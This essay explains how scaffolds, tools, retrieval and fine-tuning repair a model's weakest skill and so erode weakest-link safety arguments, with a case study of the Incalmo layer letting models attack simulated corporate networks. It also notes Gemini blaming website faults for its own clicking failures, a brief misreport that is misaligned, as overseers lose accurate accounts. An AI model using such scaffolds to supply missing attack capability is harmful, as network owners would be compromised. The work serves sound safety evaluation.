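# How scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning cheaply repair an AI model's weakest capability

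## How one missing skill can make a capable model look safe

Some arguments that an AI model is safe depend on the model lacking one skill. Large language models can have expert knowledge and reason well but still lose track of what they are doing in long tasks or fail to operate the software a task requires. Engineers can often add the missing skill with extra software, outside tools, documents or a little more training, without building a new model.

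In a hypothetical case, a company has a model that answers graduate-level questions in chemistry and biology and writes good code. Its testers find that the model handles most projects a skilled person would finish within an hour. On longer ones, it repeats steps, drops earlier decisions and builds on its own mistakes. Breaking into a hospital's network and staying there unnoticed would take a person weeks, so the company concludes that the model could not carry out a long harmful plan like that.

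Professional evaluators reason in a similar way, though with more safeguards. In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the model runs. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR extended the trend to a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. From this, it judged that OpenAI's models of the next six months were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to keep themselves running outside human control. Poor reliability was a main reason in both cases. Unlike the imaginary company, METR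 put a time limit on its judgement and checked whether different software around the model would change it.

### Why models are strong and weak in odd places

A capability profile lists a model's level on each of many skills instead of giving one overall score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds one from tests of human cognition. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth ten points, and scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

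| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 has full marks in two rows and zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) measured newer systems, including Google's Gemini 3 models, and found that language and stored facts were among their strongest abilities and planning actions was among their weakest. The systems differed more in overall level than in their relative strengths and weaknesses. Several developers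 could therefore be relying on the same weak skill for safety, and one repair method might work on all their models.

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues. Some of the consultants had access to GPT-4, which improved their work on 18 realistic tasks. But on a business problem beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The paper describes the limit of AI ability as a jagged frontier, with tasks that seem equally hard to a person falling on either side.

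In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner described models that scored around 50% on PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Google's Gemini, competing in a public experiment to sell merchandise online, made some sales but could not click buttons properly. Its blog post about the experiment attributed the problem to faults in the website.

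Toner suggests several causes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best where a computer can check the result, so models have improved faster at mathematics and code than at business strategy or event planning. A codebase is plain text that anyone can paste into a model's input, whereas work in a university's finance office depends on awkward web portals, out-of-date guidance and knowing which colleague to ring. Hostile settings and physical work bring other difficulties. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that models lack some of the mental processes behind human performance, such as keeping track of one's own thinking, so human intuitions about how skill carries over between tasks are badly wrong for AI. There is still no full explanation. According to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), researchers rarely know which intermediate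 results a task needs, or whether a large model computes and uses them.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the average of a human reference group and divide by that group's standard deviation. After capping extreme values, they take the standard deviation of the results across tasks as the jaggedness index. A model scores zero if it is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task.

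The worked example from Morris and colleagues uses only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual reasoning, and the index fell to 0.91. The weaker skill gained about five times as much as the stronger one. Two benchmarks cannot establish a trend, but they show how much a weak skill can improve in one model generation. The index also describes the model without tools, and Morris and colleagues warn that calculators, search engines and other tools could change performance substantially.

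### Weakest links and sums

A weakest-link argument is the claim that a system cannot do something dangerous because it lacks one skill the task requires. The safety margin is the distance between what the system can do now and the level at which it would be dangerous, and under this argument it depends entirely on the missing skill. In the imaginary case, the margin is the gap between an hour and several weeks, and no improvement in the model's chemistry would narrow it.

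Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine whose worst parts limit its power, and note that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by having no long-term memory. Morris and colleagues apply the idea to safety. A very jagged system, meaning one with very uneven abilities, may be a specialist that cannot carry out a plan spanning several domains without people to fill the gaps. They think this arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than a system with more even abilities. Their example is planning a biological attack, which takes both reasoning and domain knowledge and rarely depends on one narrow skill.

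On the opposing view, danger adds up across skills. Every strength contributes something, and a great strength can make up for a weakness, so a model with expert chemistry and strong coding skills is already a good part of the way to being dangerous. Roughly, danger depends on a model's lowest skill score under the weakest-link argument and on the sum of its scores under the additive view, which is why GPT-5 looks harmless under the first and worrying under the second.

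A missing skill may well stop a model that acts alone, because it needs every skill the plan requires, but a model advising a competent criminal needs only the skills the criminal lacks. Some weaknesses even make a model more dangerous. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging a user's moral intent.

Coey also objects to judging a model by its worst skill because, if its skills are very uneven, its average and best skills will be far above human level by the time the worst one gets there. Coey calls the worst skill "a lagging indicator, closer to the opposite of caution", even though judging by it feels conservative. The objection is strongest where somebody can quickly improve that skill.

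### Four ways to supply a missing skill

A repair is anything added after a model's main training that gives the model a skill it lacked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the field's recent gains to new techniques that improve performance after initial training. Repairs are among the cheaper of these techniques, and there are four kinds.

Tool access lets a model call outside programs. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) describes how this changed AI-made slide decks. For over a year, language models had been able to do the intellectually demanding part, turning a source document into a sound summary, but the slides stayed dull because the models had to build them by writing code. The slides improved suddenly when Google connected its Gemini model to a much better image generator.

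Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. A model whose training data ended in January has no information about a drug that regulators approved in June, but it can answer questions about the drug once a search program supplies the official leaflet.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and organises its steps. For the model that loses track after an hour, a scaffold might split a three-week project into hour-long pieces, keep a file of decisions, load the file at the start of each piece and run tests before moving on. This directly addresses the weakness that matters for long work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

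Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples or tasks. A model that repeatedly gets the commands of an unfamiliar laboratory program wrong may get them right after training on a few hundred worked examples.

Hendrycks and colleagues call some of these additions "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are a poor substitute for memory because they take a lot of computing power and are inadequate for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That may be right as a point about general intelligence. For safety, though, a clumsy workaround that gets a harmful task done is as bad as an elegant one, and someone who can try many times needs it to work only once.

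Some repairs bring out a latent skill, one that is already in the model's weights (the numbers set by training) but that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Failure on a given prompt is therefore weak evidence that the skill is absent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can turn success into failure in ways that are difficult to predict. In the drug leaflet example, rewording the prompt would not help, because the missing fact was not in the model's training data.

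Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task. METR, for instance, chooses a scaffold and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before running the real test. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test result and what the same model achieves with better elicitation, and it can be large. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at less than one hour in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and at 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. The comparison is rough because the task sets were not identical. Still, an evaluator who had used only Codex would have reported much the same limit as the imaginary company's testers did.

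### How the margin disappears

The failure begins when testers find that a model lacks one skill. The developer relies on that gap for safety and treats the model's strengths as harmless while it lasts. Then someone supplies the skill without training a new model. The developer might do it in a product update, or a customer might write a better scaffold. If the weights are public, anyone could do it. The testers were right about the model they tested, but people are now using a different system.

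Fixing the missing skill can improve a model abruptly because its other skills are already in place. Mollick calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term the historian Thomas Hughes used in his work on the growth of electrical systems for the single problem that holds a whole system back. Such a weakness can make it seem that AI will never manage a task. Once a laboratory fixes it, Mollick writes, "the entire system can jump forward", and he expects little warning.

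New models also shrink safety margins quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the longest measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, though the uncertainty range for the newer figure was 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that by November 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Evaluators know to test a new model when it is released, but a better scaffold can arrive as a routine software update that they may not know to test.

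A developer looking for a model's weak link today would probably choose judgement over endurance. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. It is not yet clear whether anyone can repair judgement as easily as memory. Success in work that requires judgement is hard to check, which makes it hard to train for.

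Jaggedness makes it look feasible to use AI systems for alignment research (the work of making AI reliably do what people intend) while the systems are still too weak to be dangerous. Morris and colleagues observe that engineering is a bottleneck in much machine-learning research, so a model with strong coding skills could speed up the work even if it had few good research ideas of its own. But the model would stay harmless only if it continued to lack some other skill. If that skill is the ability to work for weeks without losing track, the researchers have good reason to add it themselves, because it would make the model a far better assistant.

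## Why the weakest skill is the one most worth repairing

How much a repair adds depends on how a model's separate skills combine to finish a job. Suppose a job has n parts, each needing a different skill, and the scores q₁ to qₙ measure how well a model does each part on a scale from 0 to 1. The example below uses a model that scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 on a four-part job.

### From the minimum to the average

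The strictest weakest-link rule takes the minimum. The example model scores 0.10 overall, and improving any of its three strong skills would change nothing.

A less strict rule multiplies the scores. It comes from development economics, where Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used it to describe work in which one mistake can ruin the product. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-ring seals failed in the cold. Kremer defines a worker's skill at a task as the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A skill of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of perfect work and a 5% chance of ruining everything, or work that always costs the product 5% of its value. Workers make their mistakes independently, so the share of value left after all the tasks is

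Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Kremer's full formula also has terms for capital and the scale of production, which make no difference here. The example model's scores multiply to 0.081, so if the scores are chances of success, the model finishes the job about one time in twelve.

The third rule is the average, which corresponds to the additive view of danger. It gives the model 0.725, so the model looks fairly capable.

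Economists have a single formula that runs from the minimum to the average, the constant-elasticity function:

C = ((q₁ʳ + q₂ʳ + … + qₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

The number r controls how much a high score on one skill can make up for a low score on another. At r = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and as r falls, low scores count for more. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of Kremer's product and so ranks models with the same number of skills in the same order as the product does. At r = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as r approaches minus infinity it approaches the minimum. This is because every score divided by the lowest one is 1 or more, and a large negative power shrinks any number above 1 to almost nothing. Only the weakest skill then counts in the sum, and the factor of 1/n, raised to the power 1/r, tends to 1. The example model already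 scores 0.115 at r = −10.

### Where an improvement pays most

Suppose an engineer can either repair the last skill, raising it from 0.10 to 0.80, or make the first skill perfect.

| Rule | Before | Last skill raised to 0.80 | First skill raised to 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Harmonic mean (r = −1) | 0.303 | 0.896 | 0.304 |
| Geometric mean (r near 0) | 0.534 | 0.898 | 0.541 |
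| Average (r = 1) | 0.725 | 0.900 | 0.738 |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.650 | 0.086 |

Under the product rule, repairing the weakest skill makes the model eight times as capable, while perfecting the first skill adds about 5%. The minimum also rises eightfold with the repair and doesn't change without it. Even the average rises by about a quarter.

The comparison favors the repair because the repair raises one skill by 0.70, while the alternative raises another by only 0.05. It is fairer to compare equal gains. Under the average, a gain of 0.01 in any skill adds 0.0025. Under the product rule, the return on a small improvement in skill i is the product of all the other skills, or Y/qᵢ. Since Y is the same for every skill, the return is largest where qᵢ is smallest. The return is 0.812 for the last skill and 0.086 for the first, so a small gain in the last skill raises Y 9.5 times as much as an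 equal gain in the first.

In the constant-elasticity formula, the ratio of the gain from improving skill i to the gain from improving skill j is (qⱼ/qᵢ)^(1−r), where q is a skill's score. If skill i scores 0.10 and skill j scores 0.95, the ratio is 1 at r = 1, 9.5 near r = 0, about 90 at r = −1 and about 860 at r = −2. The ratio grows as r falls because a lower r means that the weakest skill limits overall performance more. A developer whose safety argument depends on a model lacking one skill is therefore relying on the absence of the skill that its customers, competitors and engineers have the most reason to add.

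This reasoning leaves out the effort each repair takes. Raising any skill by 1% of its current level raises the product by 1%, whether the skill is weak or strong. The weakest skill just has more room to improve, since a skill at 0.10 can grow tenfold while one at 0.95 can grow by only about 5%. If a skill is weak because it is very hard to teach, the effort of repairing it could cancel the benefit, and the only way to find out is to measure that effort.

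Repairing the weakest skill also helps more as the other skills improve. In Kremer's model, firms with good workers in every other job bid the most for a good worker in the last one. Likewise, each unit of improvement in the example model's fourth skill is worth 0.812 because the other three are so strong. It would be worth 0.125 if they were all at 0.50. Improving a model's reasoning or coding therefore makes it more worthwhile to fix its memory.

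Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the constant-elasticity formula to the skill scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. The model scored 58% by the average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. Fourati then imagined a successor that improved only at storing long-term memories, from 0% to 30%. This would raise the average by three points, the geometric mean to roughly 55% and the harmonic mean to about 50%. The size of the last two jumps is partly an artefact. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 reaches 16% only because Fourati replaced its zero with a tiny positive number, though both means would still rise if a different tiny number were used.

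Kremer assumes that quantity cannot make up for poor quality, because two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. This assumption fits software badly, because running a program again costs little. If someone can recognise a success and each attempt is independent, an AI model that succeeds at a step 10% of the time will get through it within 16 tries 81% of the time. Attempts by the same model tend to go wrong in similar ways, so the true figure would often be lower. Still, where checking is easy, repetition alone can partly repair a weak skill.

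### What is left after a repair

If the danger line under the minimum rule is 0.50, the example model starts with a safety margin of 0.40. Raising its last skill to 0.80 removes that margin, because its other skills were already above the line. A model with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.10 would still have a margin of 0.10 after the same repair. Once a repair lifts the weakest skill past the second-weakest, the second-weakest sets the margin.

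Two models with the same weakest score can therefore differ greatly in how safe they are, and reporting only the weakest skill hides the difference. On the profile from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5's next-lowest score after memory storage is speed, at 3 out of 10, followed by three skills at 4. These weaknesses can protect against a dangerous task only if it requires those skills, and slowness may not matter to someone with months to spare.

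The product rule gives a different answer, because every imperfect skill lowers the result. If the danger line is a 50% chance of success, the example model's last skill has to reach only 0.62, well below the other three. A model whose other skills were all at 0.70 would stay below the line even with a perfect fourth skill, since 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 is 0.343. Several middling skills can therefore combine to keep a model below the line when none of them would do so alone. A modest improvement could remove that protection, though, since raising the three skills to 0.80 brings the product to 0.512 if the fourth is perfect, just above the line.

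### Why developers work on the weakest part

Hughes's term "reverse salient" comes from military history, where it describes a stretch of the front line that lags behind the advance. His main example was Thomas Edison's early electricity networks, which used low-voltage direct current and could not carry power far at a reasonable cost. Edison added a third wire and tried different arrangements of generators and storage batteries, but the problem went away only when alternating current replaced the system. A bottleneck can go unnoticed for years if people are content with the system. It becomes a reverse salient once they want more from the system and the bottleneck prevents it.

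In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick argues that AI companies concentrate their work on the skills that hold their models back. Models improved rapidly at mathematics, for example, once it became an obvious barrier. He also describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are detailed summaries of medical evidence. The work took two days, compared with an estimated 12 work-years by the usual methods, and the system was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but they meant that people still had to be involved. Adding email and file access is a small task compared with building a system that can assess medical evidence.

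Other bottlenecks are harder to remove. Mollick suspects that permanent memory may be harder than researchers expect, and some obstacles have nothing to do with the model's ability. A drug trial needs real patients and time to monitor them, no matter how good the model that proposed the drug is.

Economists who study weak links are more cautious about how quickly growth will speed up. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy with a constant-elasticity formula in which r is below zero, so if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. In a simulation that continues historical patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In a second version, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive only when machines take over the last weak links, and incomes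 become infinite around 2060.

Jones and Tonetti's history of American business supports working on weak links. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the private sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Making machines better only at the tasks they already did would have achieved little. The 87% figure is rough because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines took over each year, a step they call "heroic".

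In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects to the slow forecasts because new ideas in the Jones and Tonetti model improve every task at once, whereas real inventors have strong incentives to aim at bottlenecks. The objection matters even more for a single AI system than for an economy, because an economy contains a vast number of tasks, many of them physical, while a harmful plan may have only a handful of weak steps that software could fix. Slow growth across the economy is therefore poor evidence that a particular weakness in an AI system will last.

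### When a person supplies the missing skill

Nobody has to improve the model itself if a person can do the part it is bad at. Coey describes this with a toy version of the O-ring model. The human and the AI each have a score for every task, and a scaffold is an investment that lets the AI do some tasks and not others. If scaffolds are cheap enough, each task goes to whichever of the two does it better, and output is

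max(human₁, AI₁) × max(human₂, AI₂) × … × max(humanₙ, AIₙ)

The example model can be paired with a person who scores 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90 on the four parts of the job. Alone, neither is close to finishing the job reliably, since the model's scores multiply to 0.081 and the person's to 0.108. Together they reach 0.731 without either learning anything new, because the model does the first three parts and the person does the fourth. Coey adds that scaffolds may become cheap if an AI can tell which tasks to pass to a human.

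Gans and Goldfarb point out a further gain in *O-Ring Automation*, which is that each task a machine takes over leaves the worker more time for the rest. In the example, the person could spend all of their time on the fourth part and might do better than 0.90.

Coey's limit case is work that does not split neatly. Suppose the example job comes only as two bundles, with the first two parts in one and the last two in the other. The model takes the first bundle, at 0.903. In the second, the model scores 0.90 on one part but 0.10 on the other, so the person does both, at 0.360. Output falls from 0.731 to 0.325. If the job does not split at all, the best choice is to give everything to the person, at 0.108. Unevenness is useful only when somebody can separate the parts the model does well from those it does badly, and Coey expects large economic incentives to reorganise jobs to make this possible.

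The assumption that scaffolding takes little time or effort is a strong one. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), hand-offs and checks take time, which changes who should do each step. One example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. An AI can do the three middle steps in one run, with a person checking only the draft. If a person took over the analysis, the AI's work would be split into two runs and need a second check. A firm may therefore leave a step to the AI even though a person would do it better.

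Actual use of AI fits this account. Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people give to AI come in consecutive blocks far more often than they would by chance. People were also more likely to give AI the same kind of step in workflows where AI did the neighbouring steps. Part of the evidence depends on a language model's guess at the order of tasks in each occupation, but business processes documented by practitioners showed the same clustering.

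When hand-offs between a model and a person take a lot of effort, it is harder for the person to cover the model's weakness in the middle of a long job. Repairing the weakness also becomes more valuable, because it joins two short runs into one long one and removes a check. Demirer and colleagues show that the effect can be abrupt. Small improvements may change little until the AI is reliable enough for longer runs and the firm reorganises the work around them.

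People can also choose a job to suit the model. Coey expects them to build new sequences of tasks in which the AI does well at every step. Someone planning harm could likewise choose a plan that does not need the model's missing skill. A single strength may be enough for some plans. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may speed up AI's risks even as they slow its benefits, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. A model that is superhuman at software engineering could help an attacker break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. For such an attack, r in the formula may be far above 1, which means the best skill counts most and the weakest hardly matters.

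### Whether several weak skills protect better than one

A developer could reply that its model lacks several skills and that an attacker would have to supply them all. Suppose three skills are missing and each has a 1/2 chance of being repaired within a year. If the repairs are independent, the chance that all three are made within the year is 1/8, much lower than the 1/2 chance for a single skill.

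The advantage fades with time. At the same yearly odds, the chance that all three skills have been repaired is 42% after two years and 67% after three. A single missing skill has an even chance of being repaired within one year, and three independent ones have an even chance of all being repaired within about 2.3 years, so tripling the number of missing skills only slightly more than doubles the delay.

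The assumption that the skills are repaired independently is also doubtful. If one repair lifts all three, the chance that all three are repaired within a year is 1/2, four times the 1/8 chance under independence. The chance is still well above 1/8 when a shared repair is only a possibility. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a shared repair within the year, and separate repairs bring each skill's total chance up to 1/2. The chance that all three are repaired is then 28%. A scaffold that keeps good notes could be a shared repair, because it might help a model store facts, find them again and keep track of a long task.

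When a model has several weak skills, repairing only one may add little. If it has one skill at 0.95 and three at 0.10, and each repair raises a weak skill to 0.80, then under the product rule the first repair adds less than 0.01 to the model's capability and the third adds 0.43, 64 times as much. The small first gain may discourage anyone from starting, which helps the developer's case. But each repair makes the next one more valuable, and a developer or attacker who foresees the final gain may make all three repairs together. Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion about firms, where it can make sense to automate several tasks at once or not at all.

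Test scores suggest that AI skills tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks always rank the models in the same order. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of this correlation arises because models improve over time. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, even if the skills tested are unrelated.

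The figures also compare whole models, which differ in size, training data and much else, so they do not show the effect of a single repair. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each of them. The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's Claude models, which were better than their general level would suggest at multi-step computer tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

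Suppose a developer relies on a model being weak at three skills to keep it safe. If those weaknesses share a cause, one advance could remove all three. If they are separate, the developer is safer only if nobody wants to pay for all three repairs, and companies that sell general-purpose assistants usually do. Testers could find out how separate the skills are by applying the most likely repair to one of them and then measuring all three again.

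## Tools and retrieval that supply missing knowledge and execution

One way to repair a weak skill is to leave the model as it is and give the work to another program. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can use a calculator, and a model that lacks a fact can search for it. In both cases, the model only has to write and read text.

### How tool calls and retrieval work

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything already in the model's input. The software around the model can add to that input at any moment, so the model and the software can pass work back and forth. Suppose a customer asks for the price of 386 boxes at £47.15 each.

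1. Before the conversation starts, the software gives the model a short description of the calculator and the format for using it.
2. The model reads the customer's question and writes a request in that format, with the calculator's name and the sum 386 × 47.15.
3. The software spots the request, pauses the model and runs the calculator.
4. The software adds the result, 18,199.90, to the model's input as text.
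5. The model starts writing again and gives the customer a price of £18,199.90.

The model does not run anything itself. A database, a weather service or the controls of a laboratory robot could replace the calculator, as long as the replacement accepts and returns text.

Retrieval supplies knowledge in a similar way. A developer first splits documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, a search program scores each passage by the words it shares with the question or by how close the two are in meaning. The software adds the best few passages to the model's input, where the model can use them to write its answer. In simple systems, the software searches automatically, using the user's words. In others, the search is a tool call, so the model writes the query and can try different words if the first results are poor.

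Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has the knowledge only while the retrieved passages are in its context. This limit offers little protection when the documents are easy to find. Even if a developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data, the model may still get it through a search engine.

A model with a tool no longer needs the skill itself, but it must recognise when to call the tool, write a sensible request and use the answer. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a bad request. The model was processing a text that mentioned 85 hospital patients, followed by "23%" in brackets. It used its calculator to divide 85 by 23 and got 3.70. The division was correct, but the result didn't help with the text.

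### From Toolformer to standard equipment

Toolformer showed early on that a small model with tools could beat a much larger one without them. Schick and colleagues gave GPT-J, a public model with 6.7 billion parameters, a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system. After seeing a few examples, the model added possible tool calls to ordinary web text. Software ran the calls and kept the ones whose results made the next words easier to predict. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls included, so it learned when a tool helps without thousands of hand-labelled examples.

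They compared it with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Small model, tools off | Small model, tools on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a factual statement (T-REx) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Questions that depend on today's date (Dateset) | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

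The tools took the small model from behind GPT-3 to well ahead of it on facts and arithmetic. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that achieving the same gains on facts, arithmetic and dates without tools would have taken more than 20 times the training compute.

These early tools were crude. The question-answering system was a language model with access to documents, so on the factual statements it often supplied the whole answer. On the date questions, the small model used its calendar only 55% of the time. On trivia, the search engine often returned passages that had little to do with the question, and the model could not reword its query and try again.

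A model also has to be good enough to use a tool. When Schick and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models, the smallest ones gained almost nothing from any tool except the Wikipedia search, which was easier to use. Models began to benefit at about 775 million parameters. If a tool doesn't help one model, the same tool may therefore still help its successor.

Tool use has since become standard, and developers now often publish scores for the same model with and without tools. One test they use is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. R&D World (2026) collected several models' scores from their developers' documents. The figures for Claude Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's June report on the model's abilities and risks.

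| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

The weaker a model was without tools, the more it gained from them. GPT-5.5 with tools even scored higher than Opus 4.8 without them. Four models from two companies are too few to establish a rule, especially because the companies may have supplied different tools.

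The phrase "with tools" can also cover other kinds of help. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises the test of Mythos Preview, lists web search, opening web pages and running code, along with a program that condensed the model's earlier work whenever its input grew long. That program is a memory aid and may account for part of the gain.

Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and a second model checked the transcripts for answers that came from such sites. These precautions make sense in an exam, but in real use nobody has a reason to block a page that contains the answer. The test therefore probably understates how much a search engine helps when the answer is already online.

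### Incalmo and the missing skill of execution

Exam questions mostly test knowledge, so computer security gives a clearer example of a tool repairing a model's weakness in execution. Companies hire specialists, called red teams, to attack their networks and find the gaps before criminals do. The first machine an attacker reaches rarely holds anything valuable, so an attack usually has to pass through several.

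In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested whether language models could do this kind of work unaided. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, each with 2 to 48 critical assets, such as a sensitive database or an important machine. A full attack took 5 to 104 separate tasks.

Singer and colleagues first let models type commands directly into a computer. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions that a security expert had helped to write, reached a critical asset in only 3 of the 40 networks. To find out why, they took several models' logs from a smaller set of networks and compared them with correct solutions. The models had carried out only 1% to 30% of the tasks correctly.

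The models planned badly as well as executing poorly, since 47% to 90% of their commands had nothing to do with reaching the goal. Their inputs also filled up with clutter. In one run, Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file names. Singer and colleagues think this clutter makes it harder for a model to keep to a plan, so handling the details may have caused some of the bad planning.

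Incalmo has the model choose from five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or looking for information on a machine, so the model doesn't have to learn to write better commands. A conventional program with no language model turns the chosen task into commands, runs them and reports the outcome. The model then chooses the next task.

Incalmo also uses a form of retrieval. It records the attack's findings in a database, and the model looks up facts as it needs them, so the raw output of every command no longer fills its input. Another program works out which routes through the network look possible.

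With this layer, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use. The definition of success was generous, since the model needed to reach only one critical asset in one of five tries at each network. Across its five tries, it reached every critical asset in 9 networks and at least half of the critical assets in 21. But it succeeded on all five tries in 28 networks, so luck does not explain the result.

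The Incalmo layer mattered more than model size. Singer and colleagues tried ten models from three companies on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded on at least six. Small models with Incalmo reached a critical asset in nine of the ten networks, while larger models writing their own commands did so in two. In a simulation of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, copied every database with Incalmo, while Sonnet 4 without it copied one file.

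The researchers then reintroduced the weak skill by replacing the conventional programs with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that also did the planning. The system failed on all three networks they tried. When they replaced only one program at a time, it could succeed on all three, depending on which program they replaced. This fits the product rule. If five steps each work 70% of the time, all five work only 17% of the time. The copies also had a limit of ten exchanges per task, which may have contributed to the failures.

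The model still did the planning itself, and it made mistakes. In the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 4 first took over a machine that got it no closer to its goal and then tried another. The three networks where it failed all required scans from inside the network as well as from outside, and it did not seem to allow for the two scans giving different results.

All of this took place under easy conditions, because nobody was defending the simulated networks and every weakness in them was already publicly known. Real defenders might notice an attack and stop it.

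Newer models depend less on Incalmo. When Anthropic later ran the Equifax simulation with only standard security software, Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding the target machines, although it could complete the attack with Incalmo. The newer Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack without Incalmo in two of five tries, but it still made no meaningful progress without it on five of the nine networks in the follow-up. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that models were improving at this faster than he had expected.

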